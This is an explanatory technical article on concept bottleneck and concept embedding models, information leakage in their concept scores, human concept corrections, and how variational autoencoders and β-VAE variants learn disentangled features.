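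vⱼ = pⱼ vⱼ⁺ + (1 − pⱼ) vⱼ⁻

To correct the concept, a person sets pⱼ to 1 or 0, so that f receives only one of the two vectors. That vector still comes from the image, and nothing forces it to describe only that concept. When Vandenhirtz and colleagues tested the CEM, it identified 69.6% of the birds without corrections, about as many as the stochastic CBM, but gained less from corrections. They had left out the random corrections usually made during CEM training, in order to compare methods that had not been trained for interventions.

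In *V-CEM*, De Santis, Ciravegna and colleagues (2025) argue that this dependence on the image does most harm when the image is unlike the training data. If the network cannot extract useful features from the image, both vectors may be poor, and choosing the right one does not help much. A CBM does not have this problem because a correction completely replaces the value that came from the image.

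Their variational version, V-CEM, borrows the KL term from VAEs. For each concept, the model learns two fixed points, μⱼ⁺ for "present" and μⱼ⁻ for "absent", which are the same for all images. The network still computes a vector from the image, now as a Gaussian with mean m and a standard deviation σ for each entry. A penalty pulls this Gaussian towards one with standard deviation 1 centred on the fixed point that matches the concept's value:

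KL = ½ [ ‖m − μⱼ‖² + Σ (σ² − 1 − ln σ²) ]

Here μⱼ is the matching fixed point and the sum runs over the entries of the vector. For a one-entry vector with μⱼ = 0, this is the KL formula for a comparison with the standard Gaussian. When a person corrects the concept, the program gives f the fixed point instead of the vector computed from the image. A weight on the penalty sets how closely the vectors cluster around their fixed points. When the weight is zero, the model behaves like a CEM, and as the weight grows, it behaves more like a CBM.

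De Santis and colleagues compared the designs on several datasets, including CelebA and an addition task. Each image in the addition task shows two handwritten digits side by side. The digits are the concepts, and their sum is the class. On CelebA, the concepts were seven attributes, such as smiling, and the model predicted three others, such as black hair. The table gives class accuracy on ordinary images, without corrections.

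| Model | Addition | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted network | 67.6% | 64.7% |
| CBM, linear f | 44.2% | 49.8% |
| CBM, two-layer f | 68.6% | 51.0% |
| CEM | 69.8% | 64.5% |
| V-CEM | 73.1% | 64.5% |

The CelebA column shows the benefit of the vectors. Whether someone is smiling is weak evidence of their hair colour, so a CBM has little information for predicting it. The CEM and V-CEM can pass information about hair through vectors named after other attributes, which improves accuracy but makes the concept names a poor guide to what f is using.

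De Santis and colleagues produced unfamiliar inputs by mixing the originals with increasing amounts of random noise, and then corrected wrongly predicted concepts. The corrections hardly changed the CEM's accuracy but raised V-CEM's about as much as the CBMs'. They also measured how tightly each concept's vectors cluster into "present" and "absent" groups, on a scale where 1 means compact, well-separated groups. On the addition task, V-CEM scored 0.85, near the linear CBM's 0.92 and well above the CEM's 0.65. On CelebA it scored only 0.41, closer to the CEM's 0.32 than to the CBM's 0.73, so its vectors evidently still contained a lot of image-specific information.

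Noise is also a narrow test. As it obscures the input, the corrections eventually supply nearly all the useful information, so the experiment mainly measures whether f can classify from concepts provided by someone else. De Santis and colleagues acknowledge that they tested no other kind of change, such as images from a different camera or hospital. On ordinary CelebA images, correcting the concepts slightly lowered the CBMs' accuracy.

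### What people do with the corrections

Experiments with human users are much rarer than simulations. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) asked 12 people with dermatology expertise to diagnose ten skin images each, and 104 lay people to play blackjack while a CBM suggested moves. Participants could change concept values with sliders, except in some blackjack groups. The concept explanations brought people's choices closer to the model's but did not significantly improve their accuracy, and some of the added trust was misplaced.

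Few people behaved like the simulated corrector. Five of the 12 experts and 29 of the 52 blackjack players who had sliders never changed a concept. About two thirds of the players' changes, such as moving a slider to an intermediate value or moving it repeatedly, looked more like exploration than correction. Only 29 of their 243 changes altered the model's suggested move. However, each group had only 13 players. Every group also had the model's suggestions, so the study could not show how much those suggestions helped.

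In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test with 705 participants recruited online. In one study, 363 people judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent. In the other, 342 people decided whether photographs showed a Le Conte's sparrow or a Savannah sparrow. Each CBM had six concepts, such as "time pressure" for the emails and "striped chest" for the birds, and a linear f trained independently.

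Bogani and colleagues had each participant classify ten items with one of four kinds of support: none, the model's label, the label with the detected concepts, or the label with concepts the participant could switch on and off. The researchers chose the items so that the model was right about eight of them. Participants did not learn whether their answers were correct. The table shows how often their final answers were right.

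| Support | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Label only | 81% | 79% |
| Label and fixed concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Label and editable concepts | 83% | 83% |
| Model alone, by design | 80% | 80% |

People with editable concepts did significantly better than people without support in both studies, but not significantly better than people who had only the label, so there is little evidence that the concepts themselves added much. With the sparrows, both concept conditions significantly improved on no support and the label alone did not, but this is weaker evidence than a significant difference between the concept conditions and the label alone would be.

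Bogani and colleagues see more promise in the people who used the switches. About a third of those with editable concepts never changed one. When these people were excluded, accuracy on the sparrows was 86%, significantly above the label-only group's, though barely (p = 0.049). People who choose to interact may just be more careful. Bogani and colleagues argue that this self-selection is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the same exclusion made no comparable difference with the emails. It could still contribute, since careful people may have more to gain when the concepts are easy to check. Two annotators agreed on 90% of the concepts for the sparrow images but only 74% for the emails.

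Wrongly detected concepts may also lead people to reject a correct label. When the sparrow model's label was right, people who could see the concepts but not change them tended to reject it more often as the number of wrong concepts grew. People who could change the concepts showed no such tendency. The difference between the groups was just significant (p = 0.042), in an analysis that Bogani and colleagues describe as exploratory.

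Perfect corrections would have helped the sparrow model far more. On 59 test images, it was right 81.4% of the time with its own concept predictions and 100% with the true labels. The perfect score was almost guaranteed because Bogani and colleagues had picked concepts whose labels differ between the two species, so any one label is enough to identify the species. For the emails, true labels raised accuracy only from 92.3% to 93%.

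Simulated corrections measure how well f classifies when somebody supplies the right concepts. On the sparrows, participants fell far short of the simulated ceiling. They changed only 33% of the wrongly detected concepts, and also changed 5% of the correctly detected ones. They then gave their own answer, which did not have to match the model's updated label.

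## How concept scores come to carry hidden information

A concept score is a number, while the label it is trained on usually marks the concept only as present or absent. The score can therefore carry information beyond the named concept, called leakage, which the classifier f can use. Leakage can make a CBM more accurate than its concepts should allow and can make a correct intervention worsen the prediction.

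Suppose that a model has to tell albatrosses from cormorants and has only one concept, "hooked beak". Both species have hooked beaks, so a classifier that received the true labels could only guess. But suppose that g gives every albatross a score of 0.9 and every cormorant 0.6, perhaps because an albatross's beak is larger. Both scores are above 0.5, so both count as "present", and concept accuracy is perfect. Now let f learn this rule:

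albatross score − cormorant score = 20 × (beak score) − 15

The difference is 3 for an albatross and −3 for a cormorant, so the model gives the right species a probability of 0.95 in both cases. Anyone who reads the weight of 20 will conclude that a hooked beak is strong evidence for an albatross, although both species have one. If a person looks at a cormorant, correctly confirms that its beak is hooked and sets the score to 1, the difference rises to 5 and the model switches from the correct prediction to albatross, with a probability of 0.99.

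### Two concepts that never occur

Leakage can arise even when g never sees the class labels. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* by sequentially training a model to classify handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset as odd or even. The two concepts were "is a four" and "is a five", but the training and test images included no fours or fives, so both concepts were absent from every image. With equal numbers of odd and even digits, f should have been right 50% of the time, but it was right 69% of the time.

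Mahinpei and colleagues attribute the result to how a classifier computes a probability. The score depends on an image's distance from the boundary between "four" and "not four", so two images that are clearly not fours can still get different scores. Those differences reflect how the images are distributed overall. The "is a four" score had a correlation of −0.72 with an image's position along the direction in which the images vary most, and that position alone was enough to classify 86% of the digits correctly as odd or even.

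Concept scores can carry hidden information even when the concepts are meaningless. In another test, on the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7, Mahinpei and colleagues computed a random weighted sum of the pixels for each concept and labelled the concept present if the sum fell below a random threshold. They then compared classifiers trained on these yes-or-no labels with classifiers trained on g's scores.

| Number of random concepts | Accuracy from labels | Accuracy from scores |
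|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

A similar network that received the pixels directly reached 99%. High class accuracy is therefore poor evidence that the concepts are relevant to the task. The labels column also shows that a long enough list of meaningless yes-or-no answers describes an image quite well. This is a weakness of the concept list rather than leakage as defined here, because the true labels themselves contain the information.

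### One knee concept in place of ten

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, looked for leakage by training CBMs on the knee x-rays with only one of the ten concepts at a time. They compared each CBM with a classifier that received the true value of that concept. The table gives the error in the predicted grade, with the range over the ten concepts.

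| Model | One concept | All ten concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | 0.44 to 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sequential | 0.56 to 0.76 | 0.42 |
| Independent | 0.58 to 0.79 | 0.44 |
| True concept values | 0.59 to 0.80 | 0.16 |

The joint model did nearly as well with one concept as with ten, whichever concept it used. No single feature of a knee predicts the grade that well, so the concept's score must have carried other information about the grade. Margeloiu and colleagues consider the sequential and independent models similar to the classifier given true concept values, but the sequential model's error was slightly lower for nine of the ten concepts. This fits Mahinpei and colleagues' finding that sequential training also leaks information.

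They also used saliency maps, which estimate how strongly each pixel influences an output, to test whether a concept score depends on the right part of the image. In both joint and independent bird models, the maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and none of three mapping methods highlighted the leg for "leg colour". A similar later study, *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023), found that concepts with similar predicted values often had similar maps, and that a model could predict a concept about a body part when that part was not visible.

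Margeloiu and colleagues suspect that existing saliency methods are poorly suited to concept bottlenecks, so the maps are weaker evidence than the one-concept test. The species-wide bird labels are another likely cause of misplaced maps, and Furby and colleagues warn against concluding from such data that CBMs cannot find the right features. Where a map falls also does not measure leakage, since a score could depend on the beak alone and still leak the beak's size.

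### Why joint training and missing concepts encourage leakage

In joint training, leakage lowers the total loss. In the albatross and cormorant model, with equal numbers of each species, the class loss is 0.69 if g scores every beak at 0.9, because f can do no better than chance. Lowering the cormorants' scores to 0.6 raises the average concept loss by 0.20 but cuts the class loss to 0.05. With λ = 1, the total falls by 0.44, so training pushes the model towards leakage. With λ = 0.01, the value that Koh and colleagues used for the birds, the higher concept loss adds only 0.002 to the total.

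With λ set to 5, this particular leak would add more to the total loss than it removes, but training can still produce a leak that adds less. Scores of 0.99 and 0.95 separate the species just as well if f has a weight of 150 instead of 20, and the average concept loss is then only 0.02 higher than if every score were 0.99. A larger λ therefore shrinks the gap between the scores but may not close it.

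Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, found this pattern on synthetic data, birds and skin lesions. Leakage fell as λ rose, but it levelled off above zero. When λ exceeded about 10, the models learned the class poorly or leaked more. Leakage levelled off at a higher value when f received logits than when it received probabilities, because logits can carry more extra information.

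Leakage can reduce the training loss more when the bottleneck lacks relevant concepts. A set of concepts is complete for a task if the image provides no further information about the class once the concepts are known. Mahinpei and colleagues controlled completeness in a task with three independent yes-or-no concepts, where the class was "yes" if at least two were present. They then removed the third concept from the bottleneck. The remaining two determine the class when they agree, but otherwise it depends on the missing one. A classifier given the two true labels was therefore right 75% of the time. A joint CBM with only two scores exceeded 90% for every λ up to 0.1, and each of its scores predicted the missing concept better than chance.

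In a medical example from Parisini and colleagues, a model recommends cancer treatment from concepts that describe a local biopsy, such as tumour grade, but the right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread. If the training images contain clues about the spread, the model may encode them in the tumour grade score. A doctor who corrects the grade then unknowingly erases that information too.

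In their experiments, removing a large share of the concepts increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons. Leakage also tended to rise when f was too simple for the task. When f was linear but the class depended on the concepts non-linearly, leakage rose in 7 of 9 comparisons, because g had to capture the non-linearity that f could not. They therefore advise training a classifier on the true concept labels before building a CBM. If even a flexible classifier does poorly, the concepts are incomplete.

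Whether a list of concepts is enough to identify a bird's species depends on which labels the test uses. Parisini and colleagues' classifier identified every species from the species-wide labels for all 112 bird concepts, whereas Saralajew and colleagues' best classifier reached only 37.5% with the per-image labels. Concepts that fully identify the typical bird of a species can therefore be far from sufficient for the bird in a particular image.

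### More labels for the same concepts

Labelling more images does not remove the incentive to leak. Each new image adds one class term and one set of concept terms to the joint loss, so doubling the data doubles both totals and leaves the trade-off between them unchanged. More "hooked beak" labels also provide no information about a concept that nobody labelled.

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, attribute the hidden information to the concept loss. The loss requires each unit to contain enough information to predict its concept, but does not penalize any other information in the unit. A unit could even encode the entire image and still satisfy the loss.

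More labels can make g more accurate and move its scores on clear photographs closer to 0 or 1, which leaves less room for leakage. But even a perfectly calibrated score can leak information. If a bird is standing in water, the correct probability of webbed feet may be about 0.5, and a score of 0.5 is then evidence of water in the picture that f can use. Adding labels for the missing concepts, or replacing yes-or-no labels with grades, addresses the causes of leakage more directly.

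### Measuring leakage

Concept accuracy cannot detect leakage, as the scores of 0.9 and 0.6 show. In 2025, two groups proposed measures of leakage based on information theory. The entropy H(y) is the uncertainty about the class y, which is 1 bit for two equally common species. The mutual information I(a; y) is how much knowing a reduces that uncertainty.

Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, define leakage as what the scores reveal about the class to someone who already knows the true concepts:

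I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

They estimate leakage by training one classifier on the true concepts and another on both the true concepts and the scores, then taking the difference between the classifiers' average losses. On synthetic data, the estimate generally fell when they built less leakage into the scores. It also depended on the type of classifier and was sometimes negative, although the true quantity cannot be negative.

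Parisini and colleagues measure each concept separately. Their concepts-task leakage score (CTL) compares what the score and the label reveal about the class:

CTLⱼ = max(0, [I(ĉⱼ; y) − I(cⱼ; y)] / H(y))

A second measure, the interconcept leakage score (ICL), makes a similar comparison for pairs of concepts. It is positive when the two concepts' scores carry more information about each other than their labels do.

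In the beak example, the score fully determines the species while the label gives no information about it, so CTL is 1 and Makonnen and colleagues' measure is 1 bit. The two measures can differ. If a score loses some of its own concept's information about the class but gains the same amount from elsewhere, CTL is zero while I(y; ĉ | c) is positive. CTL can also miss information that is available only from a combination of scores.

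To test their measures, Parisini and colleagues corrected all the concepts in each model and recorded how far its accuracy fell short of a classifier trained on the true labels. Across eight data settings, this shortfall correlated with CTL at between 0.49 and 0.84. CTL did better than the Oracle Impurity Score (OIS), a 2023 measure that uses small networks trained to predict each concept from the scores of the others, in all eight settings. ICL did better than OIS in only five. OIS was also well above zero for models that should not leak, and it varied widely when they recalculated it for the same model.

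Almudévar and colleagues view OIS more favourably. They left some known properties out of the concept list and measured how much the bottleneck revealed about them beyond what the true concepts did. The rank correlation between this extra information and OIS ranged from 0.66 to 0.90 across five image collections. The two groups' results may differ partly because Almudévar and colleagues compared quite different designs, while Parisini and colleagues mostly compared versions of the same design. A noisy measure can rank very different models correctly but fail on similar ones.

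### Yes-or-no concepts

The most direct remedy is to round each score to 0 or 1 before f receives it. The albatross and the cormorant then both have a beak value of 1, and f can do no better than chance at telling them apart. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested this on artificial data whose concepts were unrelated to the class. Accuracy was high with unrounded scores but fell to about 50% with rounded ones, as it should when the concepts don't help predict the class.

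Rounding also discards legitimate uncertainty, since 0.51 and 0.99 both become 1. The 2022 paper tried to recover some of it by running g several times with different randomly chosen units switched off, rounding each run's scores and averaging the resulting predictions. On a handwritten-digit task, this did no better than rounding once.

Parisini and colleagues treat a model with yes-or-no concepts and an independently trained f as free of leakage by definition. Makonnen and colleagues, following Mahinpei and colleagues, hold that yes-or-no concepts still leak, though less. If g often misses the hooked beak on cormorants but never on albatrosses, its mistakes reveal the species even after its scores are rounded to yes or no. f can learn to use those mistakes if it is trained on g's outputs, but not if it is trained on the true concept labels.

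The main drawback of limiting leakage is lower accuracy when concepts are missing. Almudévar and colleagues trained models to recognise the object's shape in MPI3D from concepts that carry little information about shape. An ordinary CBM was right 99.9% of the time, which is strong evidence of leakage. The stochastic CBM of Vandenhirtz and colleagues, whose label predictor f receives only zeros and ones, was right 24.2% of the time.

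### A side channel for what the concepts omit

Another option is to give f the missing information through extra units that have no concept labels. These units are meant to carry what the concepts omit, so that it doesn't leak into the named scores. Mahinpei and colleagues tried this by adding one unlabelled unit to their two-concept model. The unit did not reliably learn the missing concept, and the two named scores still contained information about it.

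Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that a side channel can work if training also prepares the model for corrections. The proposal adds another term to the joint loss, which is the class loss after every concept has its true value:

Σᵢ L_Y(f(g(xᵢ) with all concepts set to cᵢ), yᵢ)

The unlabelled units keep the values computed from the image. To lower this term, f has to use the corrected concepts and rely on the side channel only for the rest.

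Espinosa Zarlenga tested this on the birds with 22 concepts and 500 unlabelled units. The model identified 73.3% of the birds, against 47.6% for an independent CBM with the same concepts, and its concept scores were almost as accurate as the CBM's. Corrections improved its predictions only with the extra term. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga listed the five units with the largest weights in f. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same as in the independent CBM, nearly the same overlap as between two training runs of that CBM.

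These results show that leakage does not always prevent useful corrections. They are weaker evidence on whether a person can understand the predictions. Even when the top-five lists are similar, hundreds of smaller weights on the unlabelled units could together have a large effect, and the gain of 26 points must come largely from information outside the 22 concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that with an incomplete set of concepts, no CBM can fully explain its predictions. That seems to confuse whether the concepts are enough to predict the right species with whether they explain the model's prediction. An independent CBM with yes-or-no concepts may predict the wrong species, but its concept values fully account for the prediction it makes.

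A good response to corrections also doesn't prove that the scores mean what their names suggest. Espinosa Zarlenga trained an ordinary network with the extra term but no concept loss, and it also improved when the chosen units were set to the true labels. Parisini and colleagues found a related effect in concept embedding models, which have a "present" and an "absent" vector for each concept. On the birds and one synthetic dataset, the vector that matched the true label contained more information about the class than the other vector. A correction therefore gave f a more informative vector as well as the right concept. Parisini and colleagues conclude that these models may be unsuitable for high-risk uses.

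### Penalties on extra information

Almudévar and colleagues keep the scores continuous and penalise whatever they contain beyond the concept. In their minimal concept bottleneck model (MCBM), each bottleneck unit produces a Gaussian instead of a single number, as a latent variable does in a VAE. Training maximises

Σᵢ [ ln q(yᵢ | z) + β Σⱼ ln q(cᵢⱼ | zⱼ) − γ Σⱼ KL( p(zⱼ | xᵢ) ‖ q(zⱼ | cᵢⱼ) ) ]

The symbols have these meanings:

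- zⱼ is a value drawn from the Gaussian of the unit for concept j, and z is the list of all these values.
- q(yᵢ | z) is the probability that f gives to the correct class, so the first term is the class loss with its sign reversed.
- q(cᵢⱼ | zⱼ) is the probability that a small classifier gives to the correct concept label when it receives only zⱼ. The weight β sets the importance of this term.
- p(zⱼ | xᵢ) is the Gaussian that the network computes from the image. Its mean is mⱼ and its standard deviation is 1.
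- q(zⱼ | cᵢⱼ) is a target Gaussian that depends only on the concept label. For a yes-or-no concept, its mean tⱼ is 3 for "present" and −3 for "absent", and its standard deviation is 1.
- γ sets the strength of the penalty, which is the KL divergence from the network's Gaussian to the target.

Because both Gaussians have the same standard deviation, the KL divergence reduces to ½(mⱼ − tⱼ)². An ordinary concept loss is low for any large positive logit, so albatrosses could have a value of 6 and cormorants 2. The KL penalties for those values are 4.5 and 0.5, and they reach zero only when both values equal the target of 3. The random draws also make it harder to hide information in small differences. If the means for two equally common species differ by 0.1, the best guess from a single draw is right only 52% of the time.

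The target also makes corrections simpler, because a person can mark a concept as present by setting its value to 3, without needing Koh and colleagues' percentiles.

Almudévar and colleagues deliberately tested models with incomplete concept sets. The bird models had concepts from only 12 of 27 attribute groups, and the CIFAR-10 models had 64 of 143 concepts. "Leakage" in the table is the average share of uncertainty about the omitted, task-related properties that the bottleneck removes, beyond what the true concepts reveal.

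| Model | MPI3D leakage | MPI3D accuracy | CIFAR-10 leakage | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Bird leakage | Bird accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CBM | 28.1% | 99.9% | 18.5% | 73.8% | 3.8% | 77.6% |
| MCBM, low γ | 10.7% | 92.7% | 18.0% | 72.4% | 3.4% | 78.3% |
| MCBM, medium γ | 6.7% | 46.0% | 18.1% | 70.8% | 2.8% | 77.4% |
| MCBM, high γ | 0.0% | 24.9% | 17.6% | 70.5% | 2.4% | 73.5% |

On MPI3D, the penalty removed all the leakage, and accuracy fell to about the level of the stochastic CBM. The paper treats such a loss as a sign of success, because the model no longer relies on information outside its concepts. The evidence from photographs is weaker. Leakage hardly changed on CIFAR-10, and on the bird images it fell by little more than the variation in the results. Concept accuracy stayed almost the same, dropping from 96.3% to 95.8% on the bird images at the highest γ.

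Corrections also worked better in MCBMs than in ordinary CBMs, where correcting many concepts sometimes increased the error. MCBMs with a low or medium γ gained the most from corrections overall, especially when some concepts remained uncorrected, while a high γ helped more when people corrected most concepts. On a newer version of the Animals with Attributes dataset, where all the models leaked little, corrections worked about equally well in all of them.

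*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* uses a different penalty. Its objective is to maximise

I(Z; C) + I(C; Y) − β I(X; C)

where X is the image, Z an internal layer of the network, C the predicted concepts and Y the class. The last term penalises all the information that the concept scores hold about the image, including information about the concepts themselves, while the second term rewards any information about the class. A leak that helps to predict the class therefore counts in its favour under one term and against it under the other. The MCBM penalty targets only what goes beyond the concept label.

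Accordingly, every type of CBM tested became more accurate on the birds with this penalty, with the joint model rising from 70.8% to about 72.7%, but accuracy fell in 7 of 14 comparisons on the newer Animals with Attributes data. The paper also reports less leakage and better interventions. Those results matter more here than the accuracy gains, because a model can become more accurate either by predicting its concepts better or by leaking more.

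## How a variational autoencoder learns features from unlabelled images

Without concept labels, the features a VAE learns depend on what helps it rebuild the images and on how heavily the loss penalises stored information. *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013) introduced the model, which has two networks. The encoder turns an image into a Gaussian distribution for each latent variable, and the decoder turns a list of latent values back into an image.

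### One training step

For one image x, a training step goes as follows:

1. The encoder computes a mean μⱼ and a variance σⱼ² for each latent variable j.
2. The program draws a random number εⱼ from the standard Gaussian for each latent variable and sets zⱼ = μⱼ + σⱼεⱼ.
3. The decoder computes an image from the list of values z.
4. The program adds the reconstruction error to the KL penalty and adjusts the weights of both networks to lower the sum.

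Kingma and Welling processed 100 images per step and found that one draw per image was enough.

The second step is the reparameterisation trick. Training requires calculating how a small change in μ or σ would change the loss, and a value drawn directly from the Gaussian does not allow this. The trick draws ε at random and computes z = μ + σε, which makes z an ordinary function of μ and σ once ε is drawn. With μ = 1, σ = 0.5 and ε = −0.6, z is 0.7. Raising μ by 0.01 raises z by 0.01, and raising σ by 0.01 lowers z by 0.006. The program can therefore trace the reconstruction error back through z to the encoder's weights.

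For black-and-white images, the decoder outputs the probability that each pixel is white. The reconstruction error is then the same loss that CBMs use for yes-or-no concepts, summed over pixels instead of concepts. For colour images, the decoder can output a Gaussian for each pixel value, which gives an error based on squared differences.

### The evidence lower bound

The loss follows from treating the decoder as a way to generate images. The model draws z from a standard Gaussian p(z), called the prior, and then draws an image from the decoder's distribution p(x|z). A good model gives real images a high probability p(x), also called the evidence. Computing p(x) exactly would require averaging p(x|z) over every possible z, which is not feasible with a neural decoder.

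The encoder's distribution, q(z|x), offers a way round this. For any z, p(x) = p(x, z)/p(z|x), where p(z|x) is the true distribution of the codes that could have produced x. Taking logarithms and averaging over draws of z from q(z|x), written E_q, gives

ln p(x) = E_q[ln p(x, z) − ln p(z|x)]

Adding and subtracting ln q(z|x), and writing p(x, z) as p(x|z)p(z), gives

ln p(x) = E_q[ln p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)) + KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z|x))

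The last term contains the unknown p(z|x), but a KL divergence is never negative. Dropping it leaves the evidence lower bound, or ELBO:

ln p(x) ≥ E_q[ln p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

The loss is the ELBO with its sign reversed. Its first part is the reconstruction error and its second is the KL penalty.

Because both distributions are Gaussian, the penalty is the short KL formula given earlier. For one latent variable, ln q(z|x) averages −½ ln(2πσ²) − ½ and ln p(z) averages −½ ln(2π) − ½(μ² + σ²). The difference is

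KL = ½(μ² + σ² − ln σ² − 1)

and the penalty for an image is the sum of this quantity over its latent variables.

### What a latent variable costs

The formula gives each latent variable a penalty in nats, the unit of information based on natural logarithms (one nat is about 1.44 bits). A variable with μ = 1 and σ = 0.5 has a penalty of ½(1 + 0.25 + 1.39 − 1), or 0.82 nats. A variable with μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every image has no penalty, but it passes only noise to the decoder. Using a variable therefore lowers the loss only if it improves the reconstruction by more than its penalty. This may be why Kingma and Welling found that surplus latent variables did not cause overfitting, in which a model fits the training images at the expense of new ones.

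Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017), in *β-VAE*, raised the price by multiplying the KL term by a constant β, usually greater than 1:

loss = reconstruction error + β × KL

With β = 4, the same variable adds 3.27 nats to the loss. Suppose using it raises the decoder's probability for a white pixel from 0.5 to 0.9. The error on that pixel then falls from 0.69 to 0.11, a reduction of 0.59 nats. Using the variable therefore lowers the total loss if it improves at least two such pixels when β = 1, or at least six when β = 4.

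VAE training therefore favours the properties that change the pixels most, whether or not they matter for classification. The hooked tip of a beak may identify the species, but it affects few pixels, while the colour of the sky affects many. Higgins and colleagues report that a higher β can blur the rebuilt images and lose factors that change the pixels only slightly. If β is too high, the code has too little capacity for all the factors, and the latent variables mix them again.

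The right value of β varies between datasets because the reconstruction error depends on the number of pixels and the type of decoder. Higgins and colleagues set β to 4 for the white shapes of dSprites and 250 for CelebA.

They measured the effect on the shapes. They chose a factor, such as scale, and generated pairs of images that shared its value but differed at random in everything else. If one latent variable follows scale alone, its value should barely differ within these pairs. A linear classifier then used the average difference in each latent variable to predict which factor was fixed, and its accuracy was the score.

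| Features | Score |
|---|---|
| True factors | 100% |
| β-VAE, β = 4 | 99.2% |
| Principal component analysis | 84.9% |
| Plain VAE, β = 1 | 61.6% |
| Raw pixels | 45.8% |

The gap between the two VAEs is large, but the score is a weak test. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the pixels vary most, scored well above the plain VAE, although Higgins and colleagues say that its features do not generally match the generative factors. *Disentangling by Factorising* (Kim and Mnih, 2018) reports a more serious flaw. One model had latent variables for horizontal position, vertical position and scale but did not encode orientation. It still scored 100%, because the classifier could infer that orientation was the fixed factor when none of the three variables stayed constant.

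### Why a higher price may separate factors

*Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (Burgess, Higgins and colleagues, 2018) offers a two-part explanation. First, a large β, the weight on the KL penalty, pushes the Gaussians of different images to overlap, so the decoder sometimes receives a value that could have come from another image. This harms reconstruction least when the two images look similar, so training tends to give similar images neighbouring codes. A small step along a latent variable then makes a small change in the picture.

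To show this, they trained two models on pictures of a single blurred dot that varied only in its position. The plain VAE spread the two coordinates over four latent variables. In places, a small change in one variable made the dot jump or produced two dots. The model with β = 150 used two variables, and changing them moved the dot smoothly.

Precision also favours separate latent variables. Suppose that rebuilding the images well requires storing position more precisely than size. If one latent variable follows position and another follows size, the encoder can give the first a small σ and the second a larger one. If instead one variable follows the sum of position and size and the other follows their difference, noise in either variable blurs position and size equally. Because the encoder's noise is independent for each latent variable, it then cannot store position more precisely without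 doing the same for size. Separate variables avoid this extra precision and so incur a smaller KL penalty.

Burgess and colleagues tested which factors are worth storing first. They gave a simplified model the true factors of dSprites and gradually increased how much information it could pass to the decoder.

| Capacity | Properties that the rebuilt images reproduced |
|---|---|
| 3.1 nats | position |
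| 7.3 nats | position and scale |
| 15.4 nats | position, scale and shape |
| 23.8 nats | position, scale, shape and rotation |

They then applied the same gradual increase to a full VAE with the loss

reconstruction error + γ |KL − C|

where γ was 1,000 and the target capacity C rose from 0 to 25 nats over 100,000 training steps. On a coloured version of dSprites, separate variables followed horizontal position, vertical position, scale, shape and rotation, and three more followed colour. The rebuilt images were also sharp, which a fixed high β had not achieved. However, the evidence was a set of images judged by eye. *Closed-Loop Unsupervised Representation Disentanglement with β-VAE Distillation and Diffusion Probabilistic Feedback* (2024) objects that such a hand-made schedule is hard to control and may harm disentanglement on other datasets.

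The precision argument also does not explain why horizontal and vertical position end up in separate variables. They always received equal shares in the capacity test, so the reason cannot be a difference in value. Higgins and colleagues found that the two usually separate, but say this is not guaranteed. Statistical independence may be part of the reason. In a square picture, a shape's horizontal position gives no information about its vertical position, but positions along the two diagonals are not independent, because a shape at the far end of one diagonal must be at the middle of the other.

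### Penalising dependence directly

Two methods from 2018 target this independence. Kim and Mnih proposed FactorVAE, and Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders*, independently proposed β-TCVAE. Chen and colleagues split the KL term, averaged over all images, into three parts:

average KL = I(x; z) + TC(z) + Σⱼ KL(q(zⱼ) ‖ p(zⱼ))

Here q(z) is the distribution of codes over the whole dataset and q(zⱼ) is the distribution of one latent variable. The first part is the information the code contains about the image. The second is the total correlation, the KL divergence from q(z) to the distribution the latent variables would have if they were independent. The third measures how far each q(zⱼ) is from the standard Gaussian.

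For example, two variables that are each −1 or 1 with equal probability have a total correlation of zero if they are independent. If they are always equal, the two possible combinations each have probability ½ instead of ¼, and the total correlation is ln 2, or 0.69 nats.

β-VAE penalises all three parts, so it also discourages the information needed to rebuild the image. FactorVAE keeps the ordinary VAE loss and adds γ × TC(z). β-TCVAE multiplies only the total correlation by β, which amounts to the same loss when β = 1 + γ.

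The total correlation is hard to compute because q(z) depends on every image in the dataset. FactorVAE estimates it with an extra classifier, the discriminator. The program takes a batch of real codes and makes shuffled ones by combining the first latent value from one image with the second from another, and so on, which removes any dependence between the variables. The discriminator learns to output the probability D that a code is real. The average of ln(D/(1 − D)) over real codes estimates the total correlation. In the example of the two equal variables, a perfect discriminator gives D = 2/3 for every real code, and the estimate is again 0.69. β-TCVAE avoids the extra network by estimating the total correlation directly from the batch, but this introduces some bias.

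Kim and Mnih compared FactorVAE with β-VAE on dSprites using a new score. This score also involves holding one factor fixed, but it depends only on which latent variable varies least, so a model gets no credit for a factor that no latent variable captures. At similar reconstruction error, the best FactorVAE setting averaged 0.82 over ten training runs and the best β-VAE setting averaged 0.73. Neither method captured shape reliably. On 3D Shapes, the two methods had similar best average scores, and FactorVAE reconstructed the images slightly better. Both had trouble separating shape from scale in many runs.

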